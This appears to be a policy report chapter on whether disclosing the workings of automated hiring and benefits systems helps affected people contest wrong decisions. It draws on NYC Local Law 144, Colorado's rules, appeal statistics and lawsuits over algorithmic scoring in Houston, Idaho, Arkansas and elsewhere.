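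## Whether people read notices and contest decisions

An employer can describe its system honestly without correcting any of the system's mistakes. A wrongly rejected applicant gets an interview only if the description reaches her, she reads and understands it, she challenges the rejection, and the employer changes its decision. Some people drop out at each step.

### How the losses multiply

Let P stand for the probability of each step among the people who got through the step before it. Then:

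share of wrong decisions corrected = P(notice arrives) × P(read and understood) × P(person contests) × P(challenge succeeds)

With invented figures of 90%, 30%, 10% and 50%, this gives

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0135

or 1.35%. For 10,000 wrongly rejected people, the steps look like this:

| Step | Invented rate | People left | Share corrected if this step alone never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice arrives | 90% | 9,000 | 1.5% |
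| The person reads and understands it | 30% | 2,700 | 4.5% |
| She contests the decision | 10% | 270 | 13.5% |
| The challenge succeeds | 50% | 135 | 2.7% |

Doubling the rate at any step doubles the share of wrong decisions that are corrected. For example, a clearer letter that raised understanding from 30% to 60% would raise that share to 2.7%. The last column shows how much room each step leaves for improvement, and perfect delivery would add almost nothing. If only a tenth of the people who understand a letter contest the decision, even perfect delivery, understanding and review would correct only 10% of wrong decisions.

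The steps can also affect one another. An applicant who learns that the employer recorded her five years of experience as three understands the decision better, has more reason to complain, and has a stronger case. If understanding rose to 60%, contesting to 15% and success to 70%, the share corrected would be 5.7%, about four times the original figure. A letter could also discourage her, for example by making the process sound so automatic that complaining seems pointless.

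The formula leaves out people who contest a decision without seeing a notice and people who benefit from someone else's complaint. For example, if one applicant's complaint led the employer to fix its parser and rerun the other applications with two-column CVs, those applicants would benefit too.

### Whether the notice arrives

New York City provides the best evidence on the first step. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must commission a yearly bias audit, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates that it will use the tool. The notice must also list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, so it discloses a little more than the use of AI, but it does not have to describe the system's steps.

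In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to look for these audit reports and notices as a job seeker would. In autumn 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, they found 12 notices, or about 4%.

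The formula should not use 4% as the chance that a notice arrives, because some of these employers may not have used any automated tool. Others may have emailed the notice to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not apply. The law also lets each employer judge whether its tool is covered. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore buy the same product and have different duties. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no notice and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

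Employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study published a bias audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit they have paid for. The law doesn't forbid a tool that selects one group much less often than another, but a published audit showing this could help someone sue for discrimination. American regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate deserves a closer look if it is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. In the audits the students found, only nine of 386 such ratios were below 80%. This may be because most tools in New York select groups at similar rates, or because employers withhold unfavorable audits. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit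 and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues say their figures are consistent with selective publication but cannot prove it.

Even a published notice may not reach anyone. When the students found no notice, they had typically clicked through about 17 pages. Employers put the documents in website footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy policies and diversity statements. Some statements that the students took for notices said the company did not use automated tools. Ordinary applicants, who have no list of what to look for, would probably do worse than the trained students.

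The city did little to make up for this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of enforcement up to June of that year. City officials had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department that enforces the law. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may have improved since.

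Colorado's approach should work much better for people who have been turned down, because the employer has to send them a disclosure. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would require the disclosure to be in writing and, if the employer has two ways of reaching the person, to go through two channels, such as email and post. If email reaches 90% of people and a letter reaches 60% of the rest, 96% get the disclosure. In the invented chain, adding the letter raises the share of wrong decisions corrected from 1.35% to 1.44%, a small but worthwhile gain.

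Null compliance could become a problem in Colorado too, since the employer is again the first to judge whether its tool is covered.

### Whether people read it

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against relying on notices in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that mandated disclosure fails in nearly every field where governments have tried it, from mortgages to medical consent. It works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it to decide better. They add that each notice looks reasonable to the legislators who require it, but people receive too many to pay proper attention to each.

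There is good evidence that people ignore notices they have to look for. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of about 48,000 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most who did spent too little time on it to have read much. If job applicants behaved the same way, one or two of the 1,000 in the hiring example would follow a link labelled "more information about our automated technology".

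Defenders of disclosure reply that it can work if it is brief and reaches people when they have a choice to make. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, call this "targeted transparency". A favourite example is the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants display in their windows, a single letter that customers see just before deciding whether to go in. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that restaurants became cleaner after the grades appeared and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) later re-examined the hospital figures and found that an earlier salmonella outbreak explained the apparent fall. This weakens the example, though the general point about timing is still plausible.

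By that standard, a rejection letter is a better place for disclosure than a careers page. The letter concerns only the applicant, and it reaches her when she has just had bad news and can do something about it. Before she applies, she has little use for a description of the parser because she has no reason yet to think that anything will go wrong. But the letter only has this advantage if it is short. "Nobody read your application" is about as simple as a hygiene grade, while a full account of five steps and three suppliers is closer to a licence agreement.

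The Colorado draft sensibly requires disclosures to be in plain language, readable on a phone, accessible to people with disabilities, and available in the languages the deployer normally uses with customers. These rules don't guarantee that a disclosure contains useful information. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the New York audit reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply, and only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tools used.

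### Whether people understand it

More information about a system can make people worse at noticing its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw its formula, with the weight it gave to features such as the number of bathrooms. Some versions of the model used two features and others used eight.

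People who saw the two-feature model's formula understood it in the sense that they were the best at predicting its estimates. But they were less likely than people who had not seen the formula to correct the model when it badly overpriced odd apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. This was probably because studying the formula left them with less attention for the apartment. In a later experiment the researchers pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage shrank.

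The result is a reason to lay out disclosures carefully, even though a list of steps differs from a formula and the applicant knows her own career far better than those participants knew New York apartments. She may miss the recorded three years if the employer puts that figure at the bottom of a page about language models. She would be more likely to notice the error if the letter opened with "We recorded three years of relevant experience. Is that correct?"

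An explanation can also be easy to read but little help in contesting a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues extend their criticism of counterfactual explanations to LIME and Anchors, two other popular tools for explaining a single result.

For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in German, including job seekers, employment counsellors and retirees, to learn what affected people want to know about AI systems. Half considered an algorithm that predicts people's chances of finding work, and half considered a wristband that monitors the health of older people. Each participant had two 15-minute periods to ask a researcher anything they liked before voting on whether the system should be adopted. For the second period, the researcher gave them a list of questions that experts commonly ask.

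| Topic | Questions asked | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The system's specifications | 187 | What it takes into account, what mistakes it makes |
| How people use it | 89 | How it fits into existing procedures, what it costs |
| Background | 69 | Why the organisation wants it, who is responsible |
| Data | 43 | Where the data came from, whether they are correct |

Many of the questions in the first row came up only after participants had seen the experts' list, so that row is less impressive than it looks. But people asked about mistakes and limits without prompting, and those discussing the employment algorithm were keen to know which facts about a person it used. Participants also asked 28 questions about how a system would fit into an organisation's existing procedures. One counsellor asked what the options for correction were. These questions concern architecture in the sense that matters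 to an applicant, though few people would use that word.

After receiving the answers, four participants said they understood the system better, six said they understood it less well, and most reported no change. Nine became more confident in their vote. A fall in reported understanding can be a good sign, since the person may have discovered how much they didn't know. One counsellor who had been convinced at first said afterwards that something was missing. Another participant claimed to understand the system because of late-night television programmes about artificial intelligence.

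These people had up to half an hour with a patient expert, whereas a rejected applicant gets a letter. They were also deciding whether an organisation should adopt a system, not whether to challenge a result. For the invented chain, the most useful lesson may be that asking people whether they understand is a poor measure of the second step. It would be better to give them the letter and then ask whether a person had read the application, what the employer believed about the applicant, and where she could complain.

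### How many people contest

People rarely challenge a refusal by an American health insurer. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal website for people who buy their own insurance. In 2024, insurers denied about 85 million claims for care from providers in their networks. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or 0.3%.

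That percentage probably understates how willing people are to contest something that matters to them, because the data count claims rather than people. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, including duplicate claims and missing information, and a hospital that rebills for the same treatment may get paid without any appeal. In some cases the patient may never have owed anything. A survey is a better guide to behaviour, though it covers other problems besides denials. In 2023, KFF found that about one in ten insured adults who had experienced a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal, which happens to match the invented 10%.

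Many people also don't know that they can appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In the same survey, 40% believed they had a legal right to do so, 51% weren't sure, and 9% thought they had no such right. A sentence about this right might have helped those who didn't know, but a description of how the insurer's software works would not have.

A job applicant who knows her rights may still reasonably decide not to contest a rejection. If ten people will be interviewed for one job, an interview gives her about a 10% chance of being hired, so a challenge with a 50% chance of getting her an interview gives her a 5% chance of the job. She might do as well by spending the same evening on another application. Someone who has lost a disability benefit has much more to gain, because a successful challenge restores the benefit itself and she can't apply for it elsewhere. The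 share of people who contest decisions should therefore vary a lot between fields, which makes health insurance an imperfect guide to hiring.

### What people want from an appeal

Job seekers do value the option of an appeal. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one they would rather have assess them. Each person made eight choices. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and which safeguards it offered. They could then estimate how much each feature raised the chance that someone would choose a system:

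| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human looks again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Human assessment available from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

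Participants valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they valued it only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more when the system made more of them. Wang and colleagues think people may value a fair procedure partly for its own sake, but they are cautious about this because participants learned only that an appeal was available, not how well it worked.

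The second row is relevant to writing notices because "AI screens applicants first, human decides" fairly describes the employer in the hiring example, where nobody reads 850 of the 1,000 applications. Respondents liked that arrangement almost as much as one in which AI only makes suggestions. They may have understood it and not minded, or they may not have realized that no human considers the applicants screened out at the first stage.

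In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review, and a quick result. Wang and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the type and speed of the review mattered more than who carried it out.

Offering an appeal doesn't necessarily make people feel better about a decision, though. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against social media companies' decisions to remove content. None made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none made people feel more in control. In their appeals, people objected to the decision, the goal of moderating content, the use of automation, and the inconsistency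 of the whole system. A form that only let people report incorrect data would exclude most of these objections.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, asked 21 people who had rented out their homes how they would respond if a city's software flagged them for illegal holiday rentals. The case came from a system that Amsterdam had planned but not used. Participants wanted information that would help them understand and correct the result, but they didn't want to work through it alone. They wanted to talk to officials and outsiders such as legal advisers, get support from others in the same position, and know who was responsible. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contesting a decision is cooperative, whereas most laws treat it as something an individual does by filling in a form.

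All four studies measure what people say they want or how they feel, rather than what they do after a real rejection. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given rejected people different explanations and then counted how many appealed, or had independent reviewers judge the quality of their appeals. An employer could run a simple version by randomly sending half its rejected applicants a letter that states their recorded years of experience and the other half a letter without that figure, then comparing how many real errors each group reports. Without such a study, we can only guess how architecture disclosure affects the third step.

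### Whether a challenge succeeds

According to KFF, insurers upheld 66% of the denials that customers appealed, although its totals give 63%. Either way, about a third of appeals succeeded. Insurers reversed about 97,000 of 85 million denials, or roughly one in 900. Customers whose appeal failed could in some cases ask an independent reviewer to decide, but only about 4% did.

Appeals succeed much more often in other parts of American health insurance. According to a separate KFF analysis of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of denied requests for approval before treatment in 2023. Insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered. In these cases, a doctor often has a professional interest in the answer and knows what evidence to send. The patient is also still waiting for treatment, so an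 appeal can change whether they get it.

Neither reversal rate measures how good the reviewers are. The last step in the chain is the chance that someone whose decision was wrong succeeds on appeal, but the insurance figures also include people whose denial was right. If a third of the appealed denials were wrong, a reviewer who tossed a coin would reverse half of them, while one who never made a mistake would reverse only a third. People who appeal probably also have stronger cases than those who don't, so persuading more people to appeal could lower the success rate while correcting more mistakes.

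Disputes over credit reports are closer to the parser's error, because they concern facts in a record. For a study it reported to Congress in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission had 1,001 people review their reports from the three national credit bureaus. About a quarter found at least one potential error that could affect their credit score. About four in five of those who filed a dispute had a report changed in some way, and 13% of all participants saw a score change as a result.

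The conditions of the study help explain why this outcome is far better than in the insurance data. Participants saw their whole record, and a member of the research team went through it with them to help them spot mistakes. American law then requires a credit bureau to investigate a dispute within about 30 days and delete anything it cannot verify, so information can be deleted simply because the lender that supplied it doesn't respond. Some of the changes may therefore not have corrected mistakes. In a 2015 follow-up, nearly 70% of 121 people with an unresolved dispute still believed that some of the disputed information was wrong.

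Few people would get this far without help, so the study shows what is possible rather than what is normal. A mistake in a credit report can also affect every loan application for years, so people have more reason to correct it than to contest a rejection for one job.

### Which steps a description of the system can strengthen

Disclosing a system's architecture cannot help with the first step, which is getting the description to the people affected. That depends on rules about who must send what, and on an authority that checks whether they do. New York's experience suggests that the authority should also be able to find out whether an employer that sends nothing is exempt.

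Disclosing the architecture should help most with understanding, because it can correct the applicant's belief that a recruiter read her CV. It may also lead her to contest the decision and help her ask for the right kind of review. But if the description leaves out the recorded three years, it gives her reason to suspect an error without the evidence to show it.

The decision to contest depends more on effort and timing. An applicant could correct her extracted work history far more easily through a link with a correction button than by requesting her data and then requesting a review. Deadlines matter because the employer will not hold the job open indefinitely. In a comment on the Colorado draft, on the research site Contestability, Thornhill calls for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. In hiring, that could mean keeping one interview slot open for two weeks.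 The credit study and the Amsterdam interviews both suggest that help matters too, and an applicant might get it from a union, a legal advice centre or a named person at the employer.

The last step depends almost entirely on the review. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) counts a process with unrealistic standards or no remedies as a failure to let people contest decisions, even if the process formally exists. It argues that research and regulation have concentrated on telling people why a decision went against them and have paid much less attention to evidence, who hears the challenge, and what the reviewer can do about it. If the employer answers every complaint with "our decision is final", the last factor in the formula is zero, which makes the product zero however well the letter describes the parser.

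For errors like the missing two years, an employer can avoid most of the chain by asking applicants to check their details earlier. Many application forms already fill in a work history from an uploaded CV and ask the applicant to check it before she submits. If 60% of people with a misread CV noticed and corrected the mistake on that screen, 60% of these errors would be fixed before the employer rejected anyone, compared with 1.35% in the invented chain. The applicant would only need to see "three years" next to a box she could edit, without knowing that the software is called a parser.

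## Who can use architectural detail: lawyers, auditors, journalists and regulators

A job applicant who corrects her own work history may save her application, but she can't find out that the CV parser also misreads other people's two-column CVs. A lawyer with 50 similar clients might notice the pattern, and so might an auditor who can run test files through the system. One view is therefore that architectural detail should go mainly to people with the skill to examine it and the power to act on it.

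The best evidence comes from American public agencies, which must follow fair procedures before they take away someone's job or benefits. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) describes lawsuits over disability benefits as some of the few active court challenges to decisions by algorithm. These cases include only people who found a lawyer, so we can't infer from them how often similar faults go unnoticed.

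### Houston's teacher scores

From 2011 Houston's school district rated teachers partly on how much their students' test results improved. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) describes the method. The software compared the students' progress with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

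teacher's index = score ÷ standard error

Teachers with an index below −2 fell into the lowest of five groups. Suppose two teachers both score −3, with standard errors of 1.49 and 1.51. Dividing each score by its standard error gives indexes of −2.01 and −1.99, so only the first teacher is in the lowest group. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS kept its code secret even from the district, which didn't check the scores. Teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their results and a list of the students linked to them. When their union sued, its expert saw far more of the code than a teacher could, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it wouldn't promptly correct a wrong score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district and the new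 run might change everyone else's results.

In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' procedural claim to continue. He relied on a case about air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. In that case, a description of the laboratory's methods was not enough, because the urine samples no longer existed and the controllers couldn't have them retested. Smith did not order SAS to reveal its code. He reasoned that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the agency should drop the policy that relies on it, and the company can keep its secrets.

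The two sides settled that October. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the teachers' national union. Education Week (2017) reported that the district would also pay $237,000 in legal fees.

The teachers succeeded because no one outside SAS could tell whether a score was right. Nobody ever identified a faulty component, and Smith even rejected the claim that the scores were too irrational for the district to use. An ordinary notice would not have helped, since the district already gave the teachers more than that. A full list of the system's steps would not have been enough either, because each score depended on data about other teachers' students. To check a score, an expert needed the data and the code as well as the architecture.

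### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme, which is public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for the care of adults with developmental disabilities who live at home or in the community. Around 2011, many of these adults learned that their yearly budgets had fallen by 20% or 30%. They contacted Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who asked the state why. The state replied that its budget formula was a trade secret, Eppink told Stanley (2017) in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*. The ACLU sued, and within weeks a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula. Having experts examine it cost about $50,000.

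The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) sets out the chain they found. An assessor interviewed the disabled person and usually a relative or guardian, completed a six-page form by hand, and copied the answers into a computer. Software started with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. One woman's calculation began like this:

$24,476.75 − $3,190.68 for her age + $8,881.87 for her living situation = $30,167.94

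After further adjustments, the software put the final budget into a letter.

The arithmetic was simple, but the data behind it were poor. The state started with 3,512 past records and discarded most of them because of errors and gaps, leaving 733, or 21%. One record listed a budget of $24 million. The court said the state had lost 66% of the records, apparently counting only from those that survived the first round of discards. The state expected the tool to set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of people, but never checked how many it had affected. Staff used to reconsider some budgets, and 62% of those went up, but the state abolished the procedure. Eppink asked official after official how the answers became a dollar figure, and each one named a colleague who supposedly knew.

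The letters came with copies of the completed form and the calculation, so people had more detail about their own case than most rejected job applicants would get. Judge Lynn Winmill still rejected three versions of the letter because they did not reliably explain why a budget had fallen since the previous year. A better letter might have helped someone notice that the assessor had ticked the wrong box for help with dressing, but it could not have revealed the discarded records.

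Winmill also doubted that even a good explanation would do much to help a disabled person who had to appeal alone. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice. Winmill ordered the state to plan how every participant would get a competent representative before it confirmed a cut.

An early court order in the lawsuit also restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. Courthouse News reported that a 2016 settlement would keep existing budgets in place while the state designed a new tool, which might take two years. The state later tried to withhold the manual for a replacement assessment from the people being assessed, as the publisher wanted, but the ACLU of Idaho reports that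 a judge refused to allow it. In November 2025 the organisation's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong* still described the state as having no fair new system, although the court had appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help physically disabled people received at home. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm. The Markup (2020) explains that people answered a survey about their health and whether they needed help with tasks such as eating, and the algorithm converted their answers into hours of care. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who fought the cuts.

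According to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* on Justia, seven people sued in January 2017, alleging that their hours had been cut by an average of 43%. During the lawsuit, their advocates discovered that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, a mistake that had reduced the hours of hundreds of people.

A personal letter would probably not have exposed this error. A woman with cerebral palsy could have read an accurate statement of her diagnosis and her new hours and found nothing to correct, because the error was in how the software handled the diagnosis. Her lawyers could compare several clients' cases and demand answers from the agency.

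But the court stopped the algorithm because of a flawed public notice. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that in May 2018 a judge found that the notice the agency issued when it adopted the rule had not mentioned the specific nature and significance of the change in method. The agency therefore could not use the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The notice that mattered in Arkansas was a public one, which lawyers and disability groups could have read before anybody lost care.

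The state's next system was technically simpler but also used algorithms. It found 30% of people on the programme entirely ineligible, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*.

Lawyers who have analyzed one system can use what they learned to challenge another. TechTonic Justice, whose president worked on the Arkansas case, has joined a lawsuit over cuts to home care in Nebraska. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* identifies the family of assessment tools involved, interRAI, and links it to cuts in Arkansas and Washington, D.C. The name of a component may mean nothing to a person whose care hours are cut, but these lawyers can use it to find relevant work from earlier cases. Upturn's *Calculated Need* directs other advocates to a group that offers free technical help.

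### Rotterdam's welfare investigations

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate. It scored about 30,000 people a year on 315 pieces of information, including caseworkers' impressions. The city's independent audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine *WIRED*, later obtained the model and its training data. They could then change one fact about an imaginary person and see how the score changed, which nobody under investigation could do. Their 2023 investigation found that being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch could raise someone's score.

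An accurate notice might have told a mother that software had selected her, but she needed someone to run the model on her and on a childless man in the same situation to learn that he would have scored lower. A counterfactual explanation could in principle have given her that comparison, but few cities would volunteer one. The auditors had the most practical effect, since Rotterdam had dropped the model before the journalists published. The journalists explained to the public what had been wrong with it.

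### When a court accepts secrecy

Eric Loomis contested his prison sentence in Wisconsin after the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the developer would not reveal how the tool weighted the factors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check his questionnaire answers and the public records behind the score, and that the score had not determined the sentence. But it required that sentencing judges who receive such a score also receive written warnings about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its weights.

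With access to his answers, Loomis could have found a mistake like the applicant's missing years, but he could not have determined whether the model gave too much weight to a correct answer. He needed an expert with access to the model to check that, and the court did not require the developer to disclose its secrets.

Houston had also argued that its score was only one factor. Smith didn't believe it, because the district had a target for removing low scorers and had made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts. Although the facts of the two cases differed, in both of them how much secrecy mattered legally depended heavily on how people used the score. A lawyer who accepts that "a human made the final decision" without asking what instructions that person was given may miss the best argument in the case.

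### Applicants who don't know who scored them

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software to many large employers, raises the problem on a much larger scale. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally let the age claims proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of people (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

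Applicants aged 40 or over had until March 7, 2026 to opt in to the lawsuit over Workday's AI hiring software, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026). They first had to know that the case might concern them. Many applicants see Workday's name when they create an account, but the company also sells ordinary software for receiving applications. Midpage's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, says that some employers can switch the AI features on or off. An applicant therefore can't tell from the name on the login page whether Workday's AI assessed her.

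The case has continued despite several attempts to narrow it. In June 2026 the judge mostly denied Workday's latest request to dismiss parts of the complaint, according to lawyers at Duane Morris. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a July ruling that Workday could not immediately appeal the question of whether federal age discrimination law lets job applicants sue over practices that disadvantage older people without any intent to discriminate. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

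Eightfold AI, another recruitment software company, faces a suit that is more directly about disclosure. Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed it in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), they allege that Eightfold gathers data from social media and other online sources, that it sells employers tools that rank candidates, and that applicants get no chance to correct mistakes. LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026) reported that Kistler complained to the *New York Times* that she got no feedback and so could not address the problem.

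ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) examines the plaintiffs' argument that Eightfold's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If a court agrees, candidates would gain the act's rights to see the report before they are rejected and to dispute mistakes in it.

The case is now in federal court. Eightfold moved to dismiss it in April 2026, arguing that it supplies software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). A ruling on that point would not settle whether Eightfold's scores are accurate.

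An ordinary notice could have done more here than in Houston or Arkansas. An applicant who read "Eightfold scored your application" would know whom to ask and which lawsuit to follow. But the vendor's name and one applicant's score would not prove discrimination. The Workday plaintiffs need results for large numbers of applicants to prove it, and usually only a court or a regulator can force a company to produce them.

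### Public registers

A public register lets lawyers, researchers and reporters examine a system before they have a client. Three registers cover different parts of the market:

| | UK transparency records | Dutch algorithm register | EU database of high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes entries | Mainly central government | Public bodies | Developers, and deployers that are public authorities |
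| Architecture | Supplier, models, system architecture, place in the wider process | Data, supplier, how the algorithm works | Purpose, inputs, brief account of the operating logic |
| Human involvement | Decisions people take, their training, appeals | How people intervene | No separate field, but developers usually attach the instructions for use |
| Entries | 33 in January 2025, more since | About 1,000 in 2025 | None required for hiring systems before December 2027 |

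The British records could have helped in a case like Arkansas's, because they cover how people use an output as well as how the software produces it. But a register helps only if agencies fill it in. In 2025 a parliamentary committee criticised the British government for publishing just 33 records, years after it introduced the standard. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in the Dutch central government in 2024 and found only 5% of them in the register. The Dutch register's large total also includes algorithms that aren't AI, so it doesn't show how complete the register is.

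Little published evidence shows who reads these records. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, has built its own register of automated government tools, partly through freedom of information requests. Lawyers evidently want the information and have not found enough of it in the official register.

Neither national register would list the private employer in the hiring example. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that Article 49 of the AI Act requires the EU database. That database should eventually list the vendor's product, unless the exemption for older systems applies. An applicant's lawyer could then learn from the attached instructions about the system's known risks and how the vendor intended people to supervise it. But the employer wouldn't have to register its own use of the product, so the lawyer wouldn't learn about the cut-off of 70 or the assistant who clicks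 "confirm all".

### Layered disclosure and the missing client

Layered disclosure gives each audience a different amount of detail. Every applicant receives a short notice, those who ask receive a fuller description, and authorities can obtain the complete documents. The NTIA's *Information Flow* distinguishes information that organisations "push" to people from information that people "pull" from organisations, and recommends a mix.

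For the hypothetical hiring chain, the first layer of disclosure could be three sentences about the software, the cut-off and the recruiter. The second could list the component models, their suppliers and versions, and their known weaknesses. The third would contain test results, prompts, contracts and perhaps code. In the EU, authorities can in some cases demand the source code of a high-risk system, which they must keep confidential.

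This arrangement suits the cases well. Idaho's experts needed the third layer, which most of their clients could not have used. But the experts started work only because people had noticed a sudden drop in their budgets and contacted the same lawyer. A rejected job applicant has no earlier score to compare with hers, and she doesn't know the other 849 people.

Suppose one in ten of the 850 rejected applicants asks for the second layer, and one in 20 of those takes it to an adviser. That makes about four people. If a fifth used two-column CVs, perhaps one of the four has the parser's error, and her adviser sees a single wrong date that looks like bad luck. Even if a regulator held the complete documents, no one would have a reason to open them.

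Giving experts more detail will not solve this. The first layer of disclosure has to contain something that can make an ordinary person suspicious, such as "we recorded three years of experience". It should also name the product and its version, so that a union or advice centre can recognise when several complaints concern the same software. Colorado's act makes applicants request those two facts, so the people least aware of a problem are the least likely to receive them.

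Authorities can also look for problems without waiting for a complaint. The ICO audited several British suppliers of AI recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed gender and ethnicity from details such as a candidate's name. Even a well-written rejection letter will rarely tell a candidate that the software guessed her gender, but an auditor can quickly find this out by asking for the extracted data fields.

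## What disclosure costs: secrecy, gaming, security and upkeep

Businesses object that telling people more about the systems that assess them would expose trade secrets, help people game the system, and help attackers, and that the information would go out of date before anyone read it. Each objection applies to only some facts about a system's architecture, and none is a good reason to hide the fact that nobody reads applications below the cut-off.

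Colorado's rulemaking drew these objections in unusual detail. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents consumer lenders, commented on the August draft in a 16-page letter dated September 4, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026). In October, Crenshaw sent the US Chamber of Commerce's comments on the revised draft. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on December 2 that the state had adopted its rules. Both letters came before the adoption, so the adopted text may have addressed some of their complaints.

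### Trade secrets

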